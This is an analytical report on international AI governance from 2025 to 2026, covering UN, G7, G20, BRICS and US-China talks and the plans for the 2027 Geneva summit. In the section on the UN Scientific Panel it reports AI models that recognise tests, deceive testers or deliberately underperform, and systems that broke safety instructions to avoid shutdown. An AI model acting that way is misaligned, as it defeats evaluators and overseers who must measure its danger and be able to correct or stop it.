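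Leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, took a similar position in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025. In a separate statement on AI governance, they put the UN at the centre and defended each country's right to make its own rules. They wanted fair access to technology for developing countries and named safety as one of many qualities that AI governance should have. India and China had disagreed over the Osaka Track on data in 2019, but they could agree on sovereignty over AI because it lets each keep its own policy.

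Three weeks later, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. One of its 13 points is about safety. There, the government proposes risk tests, shared information about threats, emergency responses and ways to trace the misuse of AI services. Most of the other points concern development, including infrastructure, data supply, industrial uses and help for poorer countries. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

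| Text or meeting | Safety | Sovereignty | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Testing by level of risk; human control | Suppliers respect local law; no interference through AI | Equal right to develop AI; no exclusive groups |
| BRICS statement, July 2025 | One quality among many | Each country makes its own rules | Fair access to technology |
| China's action plan, July 2025 | One of 13 points, with some detail | A guiding principle | The subject of most points |
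| World AI Conference, July 2026 | One of eight areas in a cooperation plan | Help for countries to build their own capability | The main offer to other countries |

All four include safety, so China-led forums are not concerned only with growth. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, describes China's policy as a balance between development and safety, with guidelines meant to address loss of control. It has a full chapter each on safety and inclusiveness and proposes a global system centred on the UN. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the project's two leaders, had argued after the Paris summit that frontier safety needed a separate, narrow channel.

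Zeng and colleagues support their case with figures from an OECD monitor, which counted about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, in areas ranging from privacy to digital security. The increase is weak evidence that AI became twenty times as dangerous, because many more people were using AI by 2024 and many more journalists were writing about it.

### The 2026 World AI Conference

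The 2026 World AI Conference took place in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July, together with a high-level meeting on governance. Officials expected more than 1,400 guests, over 140 forums and more than 300 new products, so it was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic event. Tanner and colleagues report that China's economic planning agency released a collection of successful AI uses from more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation. The plan's eight areas include computing, open ecosystems and security governance.

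The most important result was the agreement to establish WAICO, because an organisation with members and a headquarters can keep working between conferences. Chinese officials presented it as a way for countries to build AI capability at home and close the "intelligence gap". Experts at a Brookings discussion on 23 July, whom Tanner and colleagues do not name, were unimpressed. They noted that few signatories were African and none were Western, and one called the launch an optics exercise without clear commitments. They thought China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing models that anyone can download.

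This judgment came less than a week after the signing, so it is better evidence of what the agreement contains than of what the organisation may become. The experts also noted that the risk categories in the International AI Safety Report (misuse, malfunction and systemic risks) now appear in Chinese law. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before there was evidence of artificial general intelligence. Earlier in July, a Chinese government research academy had launched an initiative in Geneva to pool methods for evaluating AI models. China is thus doing some safety work alongside its offer of development, but it is not yet clear whether that work will take place through WAICO.

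### The scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Members serve in a personal capacity. Two are from the United States and two are from China. Balaraman Ravindran, who led the working group on safe and trusted AI for the New Delhi summit, is also a member.

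The Panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), members describe their mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". They document evidence, agreement and disagreement. According to Tanner and colleagues, Bengio and Ressa left out policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The members broadly agree on the text but do not each have to endorse every point.

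Its main warning is that AI capabilities are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. This estimate was slightly out of date by November, when the testing organisation METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

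The Panel explains in the United Nations report why tests are struggling to keep up:

- Developers know far more about their systems than governments do, and they design most of the safety tests themselves.
- A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training.
- Models now score almost perfectly on many tests, which can no longer distinguish a capable model from a better one.
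- Some models can tell when someone is testing them, and some have deceived their testers.
- AI agents carry out long tasks with several tools, and methods for assessing this are still immature.

The last three problems are worse together. A government laboratory might test whether an agent would help with a cyberattack. If the agent recognises the test and deliberately performs badly, the laboratory may underestimate the danger and approve the system. The Panel reported that AI systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid being shut down. It found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and warned that the gap between capabilities and risk management could have catastrophic results.

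In the United Nations announcement, Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious users. The lack of a guarantee does not mean that the Panel expects a catastrophe, but it is still a serious finding, since a lack of proof that AI will cause such harm is not enough to treat it as safe.

Members gave as much space to the unequal distribution of AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. According to UN trade officials whom the Panel cites, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in major discussions on AI governance. Members therefore define the AI divide as unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as unequal access to it.

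Their example from Indian healthcare shows why access alone is not enough. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It saved many patients' sight because a network of clinics could already treat those who tested positive. The same software would do little in a district where no one could treat the disease.

The employment example in the United Nations report is less convincing. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The Panel treats this difference as evidence that institutions shape AI's effects. They probably do, but the American figure covers only young workers, so part of the difference may come from which workers each study counted.

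The report gives a better reason than diplomatic convenience for pairing safety with capacity-building. Models produce unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data than in English. A safeguard designed around American bank fraud may also miss a mobile-money scam conducted in an East African language. Countries need their own testers to find such failures, and the Panel suggests national or regional AI safety institutes as one way to train them.

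It also identifies a conflict that the UN resolutions leave unresolved. Models that anyone can download help poorer countries because engineers can adapt them, keep sensitive data in the country and go on using them even if the supplier stops offering them. But the developer can do almost nothing to prevent misuse once people have the model. Resolution 79/325 lists both safe AI and open models as subjects for the Dialogue, and governments will eventually have to decide how capable a model can be before it is too dangerous to release openly.

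### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its organisers grouped the seven subjects of resolution 79/325 into four themes, which the United Nations lists in this order:

1. AI opportunities and implications
2. Bridging AI divides
3. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, together with the compatibility of national approaches
4. Human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight

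Estimates of attendance vary. CADE reports more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. According to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 4,200 participants and over 170 countries. Two other large UN meetings took place in Geneva that week, which may explain some of the difference. The UN's own figure of 163 is the best available count of countries.

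In his address, Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities, according to IISD, a research institute that covers UN meetings. He also proposed a pledge on child safety and repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons.

Ministers from developing countries mostly spoke about capacity. Indonesia's minister, Meutya Hafid, summarised her country's position as "capacity before compliance", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. She also endorsed human rights, privacy and human oversight, so she was arguing for building capacity first, not against rules. Pakistan's minister wanted a say in writing the rules and called inclusion without investment "an empty promise". She asked for shared computing power, open-source models and progress on the Global Fund.

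Some governments made proposals on safety. Germany announced a national institute to evaluate advanced AI systems. Bahrain said it was leading exploratory work on a possible global treaty about AI risks, though it was still preparing a study. India's minister of state, Kirti Vardhan Singh, spoke of human oversight, human rights and preventing misuse, and said that the New Delhi summit had reflected these principles. The New Delhi declaration, which India negotiated with 89 other countries, mentions none of the three. India's stronger language in its own speech in Geneva suggests that the need for signatures, more than a lack of Indian interest, kept these subjects out of the declaration.

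The session on safety dealt largely with oversight. According to eTrade for all, panellists said safeguards should cover a system's whole life, not just its training. Costa Rica's science and technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who co-chaired the session, said effective governance required shared standards and evidence, but not uniform rules.

The outcome document is a summary by the co-chairs, which governments did not have to negotiate or sign. In UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, it lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

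- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Differences in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so they need sustained investment and cooperation.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
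- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to make different approaches compatible.

One of the Dialogue's themes covered safety and the compatibility of national approaches. The co-chairs included compatibility in the fourth area of convergence but did not make safety an area. In the four areas, they describe risk only in general terms and single out only children for protection. They do not mention loss of control, biological weapons or cyberattacks, although the Panel had presented its warning in the same hall the day before the Dialogue ended.

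Part of this could be innocent, because the co-chairs were looking for points on which nearly everyone agreed, and a subject can be discussed for hours without producing one. But agreement that governments should prevent severe harm would hardly have been controversial, because governments had already said more than that at Bletchley Park, with China and the United States both present.

### The American position

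The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, and took part only at working level. It had let resolution 79/325 pass by consensus in August 2025 but opposed the project at a Security Council debate that September, the day before the Dialogue's formal launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios said he rejected global governance because AI adoption would suffer under "bureaucracies and centralised control", as quoted in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

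A State Department official still saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms" but opposed global standards, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The administration preferred to work with like-minded countries and feared that Russia and China could shape rules made by international bodies. In June 2026 it persuaded 34 other countries to sign a statement on AI opportunity at a meeting of Pax Silica, its own partnership on chips, AI and minerals.

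In Geneva, Strickland spoke mainly about adoption. She said companies, unlike governments, understand where AI is heading, and described voluntary cooperation as "the only AI security approach agile enough" to meet new challenges, according to the United Nations transcript. The Panel had also found that developers know much more than governments, but treated this as a reason for independent assessment. Strickland is right that a government cannot oversee a technology without help from the people who build it, but if only the companies understand the risks, nobody else can tell whether their voluntary measures are working.

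### Whether universal forums dilute safety

People who want a narrow agenda have good reason to distrust a forum open to everyone, because each additional member brings another priority and a text that must suit them all tends to lose its specifics. Experts at the Brookings discussion described the Geneva talks as abstract. They doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first agreed on particular problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving downloadable models.

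The Panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue is currently mandated to meet only once more, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, according to Tanner and colleagues and the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. An annual two-day meeting is also poorly suited to setting test thresholds for models that change every few months.

Defenders of the UN answer that a small group of AI producers has no right to make rules for everyone else. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), countries with advanced AI industries have shaped most existing frameworks, while those most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the choice of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs as an attempt to shift influence away from the usual Western countries. NYU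 Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a global roadmap anchored in the UN.

Legitimacy has practical as well as moral value. If the main producers agree that nobody should release models above a certain level of danger, other countries could still host the computers that run stolen or altered copies. Those countries have less reason to enforce the rule if they had no part in making it and suspect that it protects the producers' market. A government that helped write the rule and received help enforcing it would be a more dependable partner.

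The argument is weaker for technical work. A laboratory does not need the consent of 193 states to design a good test for biological risks, and a slow process could leave the people it is meant to represent less safe. Developing countries also emphasise different issues. Singapore has gathered scientists to agree on priorities for safety research, while the South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an organisation of developing countries, focuses on financing and capacity-building.

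The record since 2023 only partly supports the charge that universal membership dilutes discussion of safety. The Dialogue's areas of convergence are much vaguer on safety than the texts from Bletchley Park and Seoul. But the texts from the Paris and New Delhi summits had already lost that detail, even though the hosts controlled the agenda and the guest list, so universal membership cannot be the only cause. The United States, which has the most powerful AI industry, now opposes global rules, and would still oppose them in a smaller forum. A UN body also produced a far more explicit warning about loss of control than anything the leaders signed in New Delhi. It could do so because its members were scientists who did not need their governments' approval, while the Dialogue's co-chairs had to find points that many governments would recognise as common ground.

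## June to December 2026: AI risk in leaders' talks and the plan for Geneva

The AI summit series has no meeting between New Delhi in February 2026 and Geneva in June 2027. In the meantime, governments have discussed AI at the G7, the G20 and in talks between President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping, where they also had wars, trade and energy to discuss.

### The G7 at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. On 12 June the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models, citing national security. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, writes that the company shut them down worldwide without advance notice. News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a narrower order to block foreign nationals from using Anthropic's advanced models. On either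 account, the other G7 members had learned that they could suddenly lose access to American AI.

Anthropic's model Mythos finds flaws in computer code, which could help a bank repair its systems or a criminal break into them. The leaders therefore discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which approved countries or companies outside the United States could use such models to strengthen their cyber defences. Restricting a dangerous tool to trusted users is a reasonable safety measure, but it would also let Washington decide whose banks and power grids get the best protection.

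The leaders put much less in writing. About 100 words of the G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) concern AI. Leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks, including those for banks, productivity and jobs. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify good practice "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to existing G7 groups. The leaders set no deadline for any of this.

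None of the nine documents from the G7 summit in Evian was devoted to AI. Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit’s Strong Performance*, counted 182 commitments in them, including 35 on critical minerals, the most on any subject. Fourteen were on children's safety online, in a separate document that is the summit's most detailed text on digital harm. According to Bitter, commitments on digital subjects reached 47% of the total at the previous G7 summit, in Canada, and the share fell in Evian.

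Bitter thinks the substance more than made up for the lower number. He cites an agreement on "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models, but that wording is not in the growth statement. If it comes from the document on children's safety, it probably concerns harm to young users rather than the dangers that governments discussed at Bletchley Park.

The heads of several AI companies joined a G7 leaders' session for the first time at a working lunch on 17 June. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, gives the lunch's title as "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption" and puts the number of executives at around a dozen. Quartz (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for coordinated limits on chip exports to China and shared controls on access to the most powerful models. He also brought up cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Sam Altman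 of OpenAI proposed a permanent international body with "globally accepted standards for testing".

An analysis from Brookings urged the G7 to accept the executives' offer on standards, but to give governments and civil society a part in writing them and to make the results enforceable. Otherwise companies would be setting the tests for their own products, as they did after Seoul. The most specific proposals about severe risk at Evian came from two company heads, Altman and Amodei. Leaders adopted neither Altman's proposed body nor Amodei's access controls in the growth statement, the only text in which they dealt with frontier models.

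### The G20 under the US presidency

The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025. The US State Department announced three themes in *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025): affordable energy, new technologies, and prosperity through lighter regulation. The leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to South Asian Herald, so the evidence to date comes from two ministerial meetings in North Carolina.

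G20 finance ministers and central bankers met first, in Asheville on 31 August and 1 September. In their statement (G20, 2026), they treated AI mainly as a source of growth and predicted that economies that embrace it responsibly "will likely set the pace". They also recognised risks to the financial sector and the use of AI by fraudsters. They looked forward to a paper from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, on sound practices for adopting AI. China objected to four paragraphs of the statement, none of them about AI.

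The board's chair was more direct than the ministers. He told them that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*.

Innovation ministers then gathered in Chapel Hill. The United States pressed them to leave AI largely unregulated, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). A White House official had said beforehand that the United States would ask the G20 not to create new institutions for governing AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public safety. Altman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia attended in person, and Elon Musk joined by video.

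On 2 September the ministers agreed on the innovation statement of the G20 (2026). Its centrepiece, the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, has three parts:

- **Discovery.** Governments should invest in basic research, attract private money and remove bottlenecks that delay development.
- **Commercialisation.** They should promote secure testing in real conditions and make it easier to bring products to market.
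- **Adoption.** They should apply existing rules for each sector where appropriate, and keep new regulation for aspects of a technology that those rules cannot address.

TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* describes the principles as favouring rules on demonstrated harms over rules on hypothetical risks. The ministers' statement doesn't draw that distinction, although a fuller version of the principles might. The third principle could allow rules on frontier AI. A banking regulator can already deal with a biased lending model, but few countries have a regulator responsible for a model that copies itself or hides its abilities from testers. A government could fairly call that a new problem outside existing rules.

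TechRepublic also reports that all G20 members backed the principles. But the statement was issued on behalf of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", and South Asian Herald does not list South Africa among the participants in an earlier meeting that year. China and Russia did support the text.

The wording follows that of the New Delhi declaration. G20 ministers repeatedly wrote "secure and trustworthy" but used "safety" only once, in a passage about comparing test data between countries. They affirmed that consumers will decide through free competition which models best meet their needs. Competition works for qualities that buyers can judge, such as speed or price, but it does little about a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because the people at risk are not the customers.

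Privacy and data protection, which New Delhi had left out, appear three times, although the United States chaired the meeting.

The ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" but left them free to take part in international discussions, and did not rule out new international institutions. They also acknowledged the G20 AI Principles of 2019. Their main practical plans are for trials of AI in public services and training for workers. G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued the same day, deals with industrial productivity and skills.

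The Next Web acknowledges the case against new bodies: governments would design them around a technology that nobody understands well, and could be slow to correct their mistakes. That is a good argument against fixing detailed rules in a treaty, but a weaker one against a body that tests models, since testers can change their methods as models change. The Next Web also notes that a country with most of the leading developers has less to gain from international oversight than countries with none. Because the G20 works by consensus, the United States can keep new institutions out of the Miami text without the agreement of other members.

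### The United States and China

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. Xi urged Trump to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed on two arrangements, which both governments published: a dialogue between officials on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel between the two countries for AI incidents.

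ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council confirmed an "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese announcement suggests that they had not. The difference is harmless here, but it shows why an agreement described by only one side needs checking.

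Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". If an AI agent operating from servers in China shut down several American hospitals, officials in Washington might suspect the Chinese state even though a criminal gang was responsible. A quick message from Beijing, with evidence, could prevent retaliation against the wrong party. However, an AI incident is harder to identify than a nuclear launch. It could be a crime, an accident or an attack, and the country where it began may not notice it. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

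The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make relations less dependent on the two leaders. These contacts are the best reason to take the September agreement seriously, because officials who already know each other can use a channel faster in an emergency.

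The leaders met again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum guardrails" but does not define the term either.

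The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the most specific claim a day later. In a television interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview, he described an agreement that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

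These rules differ, because a drone that picks and attacks a single vehicle by itself would break the broader one but perhaps not the narrower one. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean an officer who studies each target or one who approves a list of 500 in a minute. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, so there is no agreed wording to settle the matter. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

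Even an unwritten understanding could have some value. The two presidents were discussing a danger that the AI summits had left out because they covered only civil uses. If both armies already intend to keep humans in charge of their largest weapons, a spoken promise may reassure each about the other. But such a promise is hard to check, because a human and a computer can give the same order to fire, and an outsider sees only the result.

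On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two presidents' approaches. Trump's own statements can be reconciled, because a president can want a limit on autonomous weapons, which restrains governments, without wanting regulation that restrains companies. That position would leave the companies that build the most capable models with few international obligations.

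### How much of the concern reached paper

The table separates what governments published from what officials described. It leaves out domestic programmes.

| Subject | Published text | New money or staff in the text | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 talks on AI and finance; cyber experts' work | One paragraph | None; existing groups do the work | None |
| G7 "trusted partners" scheme | Not in the growth statement | None | None |
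| G20 Carolina Principles | Yes | None | None |
| US-China dialogue | Matching announcements | None | Next exchange in November 2026 |
| US-China incident channel | Matching announcements | None | None |
| Human involvement in military decisions | None | None | None |

Leaders discussed AI risk again in these months, but little of this reached their published texts, where the wording on AI risk is far less detailed than in the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The incident channel is the clearest gain, because two rival governments published the same commitment. Its value depends on officials, procedures and definitions that the governments have not announced. It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned.

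Governments made more progress on security against AI-assisted attacks than on other kinds of AI safety. The G7 gave its cyber experts a task in June, and G20 finance ministers wanted to use AI to strengthen cyber resilience. Both steps came before such attacks rose sharply in the autumn. Banks and governments already lose money and data to hackers, so ministers can justify work on the problem without first agreeing whether a future model might escape control.

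The strongest measures in this period controlled access to AI models and chips. The US government could order Anthropic to suspend its models, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting it tightened controls on Chinese use of advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Such controls may slow a rival or keep a dangerous tool from some users, but they do not make a model safer when used by those who still have access. On this evidence, leaders were again talking about safety in their speeches, but governments reserved their strongest powers for competition and national security.

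### The plan for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next AI summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. In February 2026 its ambassador Thomas Schneider told the New Delhi summit that the government had not yet decided on a focus. By August it had chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities, which the Swiss Federal Office of Communications calls complementary:

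1. Use AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all.
2. Foster trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI.

The theme combines impact-focused and safety-focused framing, as the three goals in Seoul did. "Safe use" clearly covers a hospital that relies on a diagnostic model, but it need not cover a developer that trains a dangerous model and keeps it inside the company. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports the second priority as reliable and responsible development and use, which would include developers. The organisers will have to show in the final programme which reading they intend.

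In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Schneider compared AI to the engine (Schneider, 2026). No single institution governs engines; thousands of technical, legal and social norms cover the machines, the vehicles, the roads and the people who operate them. He therefore wanted Geneva to build on existing forums and on all four earlier summits. He also promoted the Council of Europe's AI convention, whose negotiations he had led.

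The comparison suits AI in hospitals, banks and schools, where each sector has its own dangers and often its own regulator. It fits frontier models less well, because the same model is used in all these places at once and a thief can copy it across a border in hours. Schneider himself observed that countries have harmonised their rules more for aircraft than for cars, which mostly stay local. Supporters of common safety tests for frontier models could cite his example.

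The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit. She will help shape its scientific and political direction and recruit senior participants. The ministry responsible for communications leads the preparations, together with the foreign and economics ministries. ICTjournal reports that organising the summit is expected to cost nearly 6 million Swiss francs.

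Sponsors may contribute, but the government has ruled that they must not influence the summit's strategy, official agenda or political results. The rule addresses critics' complaint since Bletchley Park that AI companies help choose which risks governments discuss. Its effect is limited because companies can have influence without being sponsors. At Evian, for example, the executives presented their proposals to the G7 as lunch guests.

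The conference organiser GenAI Zürich and the ICT4Peace Foundation, which works on technology and peace, ran an early consultation with some of the interested public. They held an invitation-only roundtable on 1 April 2026, with Schneider as one of the moderators, and collected 55 written submissions. The organisers caution in *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) that the result is not a representative survey. Contributors were frustrated with summits that produce principles and no follow-up. They asked for things people could still use afterwards, such as templates for auditing AI systems, training materials and pilot projects.

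The two main groups of subjects were trusted infrastructure, including open models and less dependence on a few dominant suppliers, and AI's effect on security, humanitarian law and human rights, especially in weapons and surveillance. Many who sent written submissions also wanted countries to use compatible methods for classifying risks and evaluating safety. Some roundtable participants preferred to move the debate from "risk rhetoric alone" towards resilience and good practice.

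Some of these requests, such as more computing power for Swiss companies and more investment in Swiss start-ups, reflect Swiss interests. Others, such as a mechanism for following up on promises, would fill a gap in the summit series. The executive summary mentions neither biological weapons nor loss of control, so this consultation gave the organisers little reason to return to the Bletchley Park programme.

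It did give them a reason to consider military AI. Much of the world's humanitarian diplomacy takes place in Geneva, and the understanding Bessent described is unwritten. A written version would be hard to negotiate at a summit of more than 100 governments, and the published priorities do not mention weapons. But governments could at least ask the United States and China to explain what they agreed to.

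The Swiss government set its priorities before the autumn's cyberattacks and before the United States and China announced their incident channel. It is unclear whether the government has changed the agenda since August. The communications office says the framework is open enough to accommodate new developments. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society will be able to propose additions before June at a series of preparatory events called Road to Geneva.

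## What the agendas imply for the ranking of risks

In 2025 the evidence on some severe AI risks grew while governments wrote less about them. According to the second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several companies released new models with extra safeguards that year because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Security analyses by AI companies also indicated that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. Yet the Paris Statement of February 2025 mentions neither danger, and the New Delhi declaration a year later names no specific danger. The shorter passages on safety therefore do not show that the risks had shrunk.

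Even a host that cared only about preventing harm would have to consider what the meeting could achieve, so its agenda might not rank risks by severity.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 100 governments meet once a year and must decide which of three risks to discuss first. Each risk would take the same amount of time to discuss. The numbers in the table are invented, and a "unit of harm" is a common measure for comparing deaths with lost money.

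| Risk | Chance over ten years | Harm if it happens | Expected harm | Share the forum can prevent | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pathogen engineered with AI help | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| Widespread bias in AI lending | 75% | 8,000 | 6,000 | 1% | 60 |
| Cross-border fraud with cloned voices | 80% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 10% | 400 |

Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by the harm it would cause, so the pathogen ranks first, lending second and fraud third. The planners then estimate how much good the meeting could do by multiplying each expected harm by the share that the forum can prevent, which moves fraud from last place to first.

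The order changes because this forum is better at some tasks than others. Fraud gangs work across borders, so governments need each other's help to trace calls and freeze money. Lending is mostly a matter for national law. Most of the 100 governments have no frontier developer to regulate, so they can do little together about the pathogen. None of the governments thought fraud was the worst of the three risks, but an outsider who saw it at the top of the agenda might conclude that they did.

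The result also depends on the forum's membership and on numbers that nobody knows well. If the chance of the pathogen were 2% instead of 1%, discussing it would prevent as much harm as discussing fraud, and at 3% it would clearly come first. Experts could easily differ by that much. A smaller meeting that included the United States and China might prevent 10% of the harm from the pathogen, or 1,000 units, in which case it should put the pathogen first. The two forums could therefore rank these topics in opposite orders on their agendas while agreeing completely about the risks.

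To infer how severe each risk is from an agenda, an observer would have to know how much the forum could do about each item, and allow for the host's industries and the signatures it wanted. It is easier to ask people what they consider most important, as the UN did in 2026.

### What the UN consultation measured

The UN received more than 1,500 submissions before its Global Dialogue. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. ITU, which helped run the Dialogue, adds that transparency, accountability and human oversight ranked high, as did AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural and linguistic effects.

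This ranking is less precise than it sounds. The UN asked respondents to choose up to four of the seven subjects in resolution 79/325 as their priorities for urgent action, but did not ask them to put those subjects in order (the question is reproduced in a submission by CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies). The ranking therefore seems to come from counting how many respondents in each group chose each subject.

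ITU's press release gives the order without percentages, so the differences could be large or tiny. For example, 80 of 100 companies might have chosen safety and 78 capacity-building, while 78 of 100 governments chose safety and 80 capacity-building. These invented figures would produce the same headline, even though the two groups would agree almost entirely.

The order of the options may also have raised the totals for safety and capacity-building. They came first and second on the form, and people tend to favour the options they read first. The order can't easily explain why governments differed from everyone else, because all the groups saw the same list. The difference between the groups is therefore more reliable than the high position of either subject.

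Public statements support the result for governments. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, examines what delegations said in Geneva and identifies universal access to AI as the only recurring theme on which governments might make commitments. Governments were divided on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, while the statements from Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights.

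A missing phrase in one speech is weak evidence of what a government wants. Japan had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which does refer to human rights. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI in September 2026, so his government was hardly opposed to international rules.

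What the other groups meant by safety is less clear. CCIA suggested that the UN combine several subjects under the heading "AI Safety", including human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight. By this definition, biased lending would be a safety problem. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also used the word broadly in his opening address, transcribed in the UN's *Setting the Scene*. He asked for common baselines for frontier systems, but his most detailed safety proposal was the pledge on children. He wanted companies to test any system a child can reach, prevent it from generating sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to human help.

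A respondent who chose safety could have been thinking of engineered pathogens, chatbots that encourage self-harm, or unreliable medical software. The consultation therefore shows that people outside government wanted the UN to work on preventing harm, but not that they wanted the narrower programme of the Bletchley Park summit.

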